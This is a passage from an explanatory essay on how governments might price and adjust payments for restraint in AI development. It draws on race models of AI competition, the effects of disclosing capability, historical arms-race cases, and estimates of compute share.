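In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude from METR's tests of public models that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

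### A price that goes out of date

None of these figures measures how fast the value of an AI programme grows, because a model that is six times cheaper to train is not necessarily worth six times as much to a government. The growth rate in this example is therefore invented. Suppose the low type signs a three-year deal when its option is worth 20. A third party holds a payment of 45 and will release it only if the state is still holding back at the end. Neither government expects the option to gain value, but it doubles every year.

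| Months after signing | Value of the low type's option (rounded) | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | The payment of 45 is more than enough |
| 4 | 25 | A payment of 25 would no longer have covered the option |
| 14 | 45 | The payment of 45 no longer covers it |
| 19 | 60 | The low type's option is worth what the high type's was at signing |
| 24 | 80 | The option is worth as much as restraint was to the paying state at signing |

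After about 14 months, the state would do better to give up the payment and resume development. This timing depends heavily on how fast the option's value grows. If the value grew sixfold a year, the payment would be too small in less than six months. If it grew by 25 per cent a year, the payment would be enough for more than three and a half years, and the deal would hold.

An option can gain value while its owner holds back. Other countries publish methods and chips get cheaper, so a late starter can get further for the same money. The option can also lose value if researchers leave and models age, as in the earlier example of a state that held back for a year. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how much of the world's progress the state holding back can copy.

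An honest statement can also become misleading over time. A government that truthfully says in January that its option is worth 20 would mislead the paying state if it repeated the figure a year later. If it had falsely claimed 60 instead, the claim would become true after 19 months, and an inspector who arrived then would find nothing wrong with it. This is another reason to expect few penalties for bluffing.

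A successful bluff could make the deal last longer, because the lowest payment a state will accept is also the first to become too small. A payment of 60 covers the low type's option for 19 months, while a payment of 25, which would have been enough at signing, covers it for less than four.

Learning the option's value is still useful if its growth is predictable. If everyone knows that the value doubles every year, a paying state that learns it once can work out the rest, and both governments can include the growth in the price. The difficulty arises when the growth is uncertain. Suppose the paying state knows that the option is worth 20 today, but that over the next year its value will either stay there or triple. A year later, the restraining state knows whether the option is worth 20 or 60, and the paying state is again uncertain.

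### Payments that adjust

The governments could agree to renegotiate every year so that they never rely on very old information. But at each review, the restraining state would have a reason to exaggerate its progress elsewhere in AI, and the paying state would have a reason to claim that progress had slowed. The talks could also fail at any review. If each review had a 10 per cent chance of failing, a deal with three reviews would have about a 27 per cent chance of collapsing.

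A payment that rises on a fixed schedule avoids these arguments but has to rise at the right speed. If the payment of 45 doubled every year, it would always be enough for the low type. But it would pass 80 after ten months, and if restraint were still worth only 80 to the paying state, that state would have a reason to stop paying.

Instead, the governments could tie the payment to AI progress elsewhere, perhaps through the score of the best public model on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The restraining state could not exaggerate that score. But if the paying state were home to the leading developers, it could hold the payment down by encouraging them to delay releases or keep their best models internal. Anthropic's unreleased models show that public models can lag behind the most capable ones. Even without manipulation, a revision like the one to Fable 5.1's score would change what one government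 owed the other.

It might be safer to tie the payment to several measures, including some that neither government controls, and to limit how much it could change in a year. The payment would then track the option's value less closely, but each government would gain less by distorting any one measure. This is a judgement about the example, and nobody has tested such a contract between states.

### Whether revealing capability helps

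If estimates go out of date, governments might show each other their latest results. Race models suggest that this could be either safer or more dangerous than secrecy. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability level between 0 and some maximum, then chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works properly with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

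The result depends on enmity, which is 0 if a team does not mind a rival winning safely and 1 if a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. It also depends on the maximum level of capability. When that maximum is high, skill matters more and cutting corners matters less. The model's formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
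|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, maximum capability 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, maximum capability 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In both rows, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones cut corners on safety, and a weak team can win only if its rival is weak too. When teams also know each other's capability, the leader cuts corners whenever its rival is close behind. The lower row shows that openness can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and skill matters little, although Armstrong and colleagues stressed that information can be dangerous.

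In that model the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. If two states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)).

The number m measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.1, a state has a 55 per cent chance of winning if m is 2, about 65 per cent if m is 6, and 88 per cent if m is 20. The model counts how much the winner gains separately, under enmity.

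Openness can reduce danger or increase it, because states compete less when they learn they are far apart in capability but cut corners to get ahead when they learn they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the second effect outweighs the first only when the race is highly decisive. In the case they plot, with enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, openness becomes more dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness (m) rises above about 6. Below that, private knowledge is more dangerous, because weak states that fear they are behind take more risks.

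The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the danger of secrecy. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build its own missiles. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the build-up, but Soviet leaders hoped to win concessions by exaggerating.

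The launch of Sputnik that same year had the opposite effect. The Soviet Union openly demonstrated its capability to a close rival, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to an American satellite project that had suffered repeated delays. The United States launched its first satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, secretly built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without starting a race.

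Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases do not test it. The satellite race also carried much less risk of a general disaster than the model assumes.

Races may become more decisive as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the United States could forecast how long the remaining work would take. It then spent heavily, kept its results secret, and went ahead with the first test even though the physicist Edward Teller feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore favour openness early in a technology's development and consider it more dangerous near the end.

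Both models fix each side's capability at the start and rule out any agreement between the sides. If capabilities change quickly, two states that were far apart in a January disclosure might be close by June. Regular disclosures would keep this information current, but both states would then also know when they had entered the most dangerous part of the race. The possibility of a deal might reduce this danger. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that information could help a leader find weak rivals and pay them not to race, citing Stafford and Trager's model of shared technology.

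For paid restraint, this suggests revealing capability while the gap is still wide and having an offer ready before it narrows. Disclosing capability with no prospect of a deal may only give a rival a reason to hurry. Emery-Xu and colleagues might doubt even this use of bargaining theory, since they argue that dividing a prize poorly describes a race that could suddenly shift power. But two governments can still agree on a price before either has won.

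### What changes slowly

Capability may change more slowly than benchmark scores suggest. Models need chips and electricity, and a country cannot acquire either quickly. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10 per cent to China. Capacity is growing fast, but a gap of seven to one cannot close during a few months of talks.

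Such estimates can still be useful when purchases are secret. For example, Stewart reported in October that trade data suggest smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia.

The main objection is that one developer may have better algorithms than another. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, a developer three months ahead gets about 1.6 times as much from the same chips, and one a year ahead gets six times as much. A lead of about 13 months would offset the gap between the American and Chinese shares.

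A lead that long would be hard to keep secret, because researchers change jobs and companies publish or copy methods. Even in cybersecurity, the best open-weight model trails the best closed models by only months, although its developers probably have fewer chips. Chip counts therefore seem good enough to estimate roughly how far a country could get in the next few months, but not to set a precise price for several years.

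The governments could also base payment on the number of chips the restraining state puts under seal, which they could count without agreeing on how capable its models were. But that state would then have a reason to buy more chips just before the count and to hide others. The price per chip would still need to change, because better algorithms would make every sealed chip more valuable to its owner.
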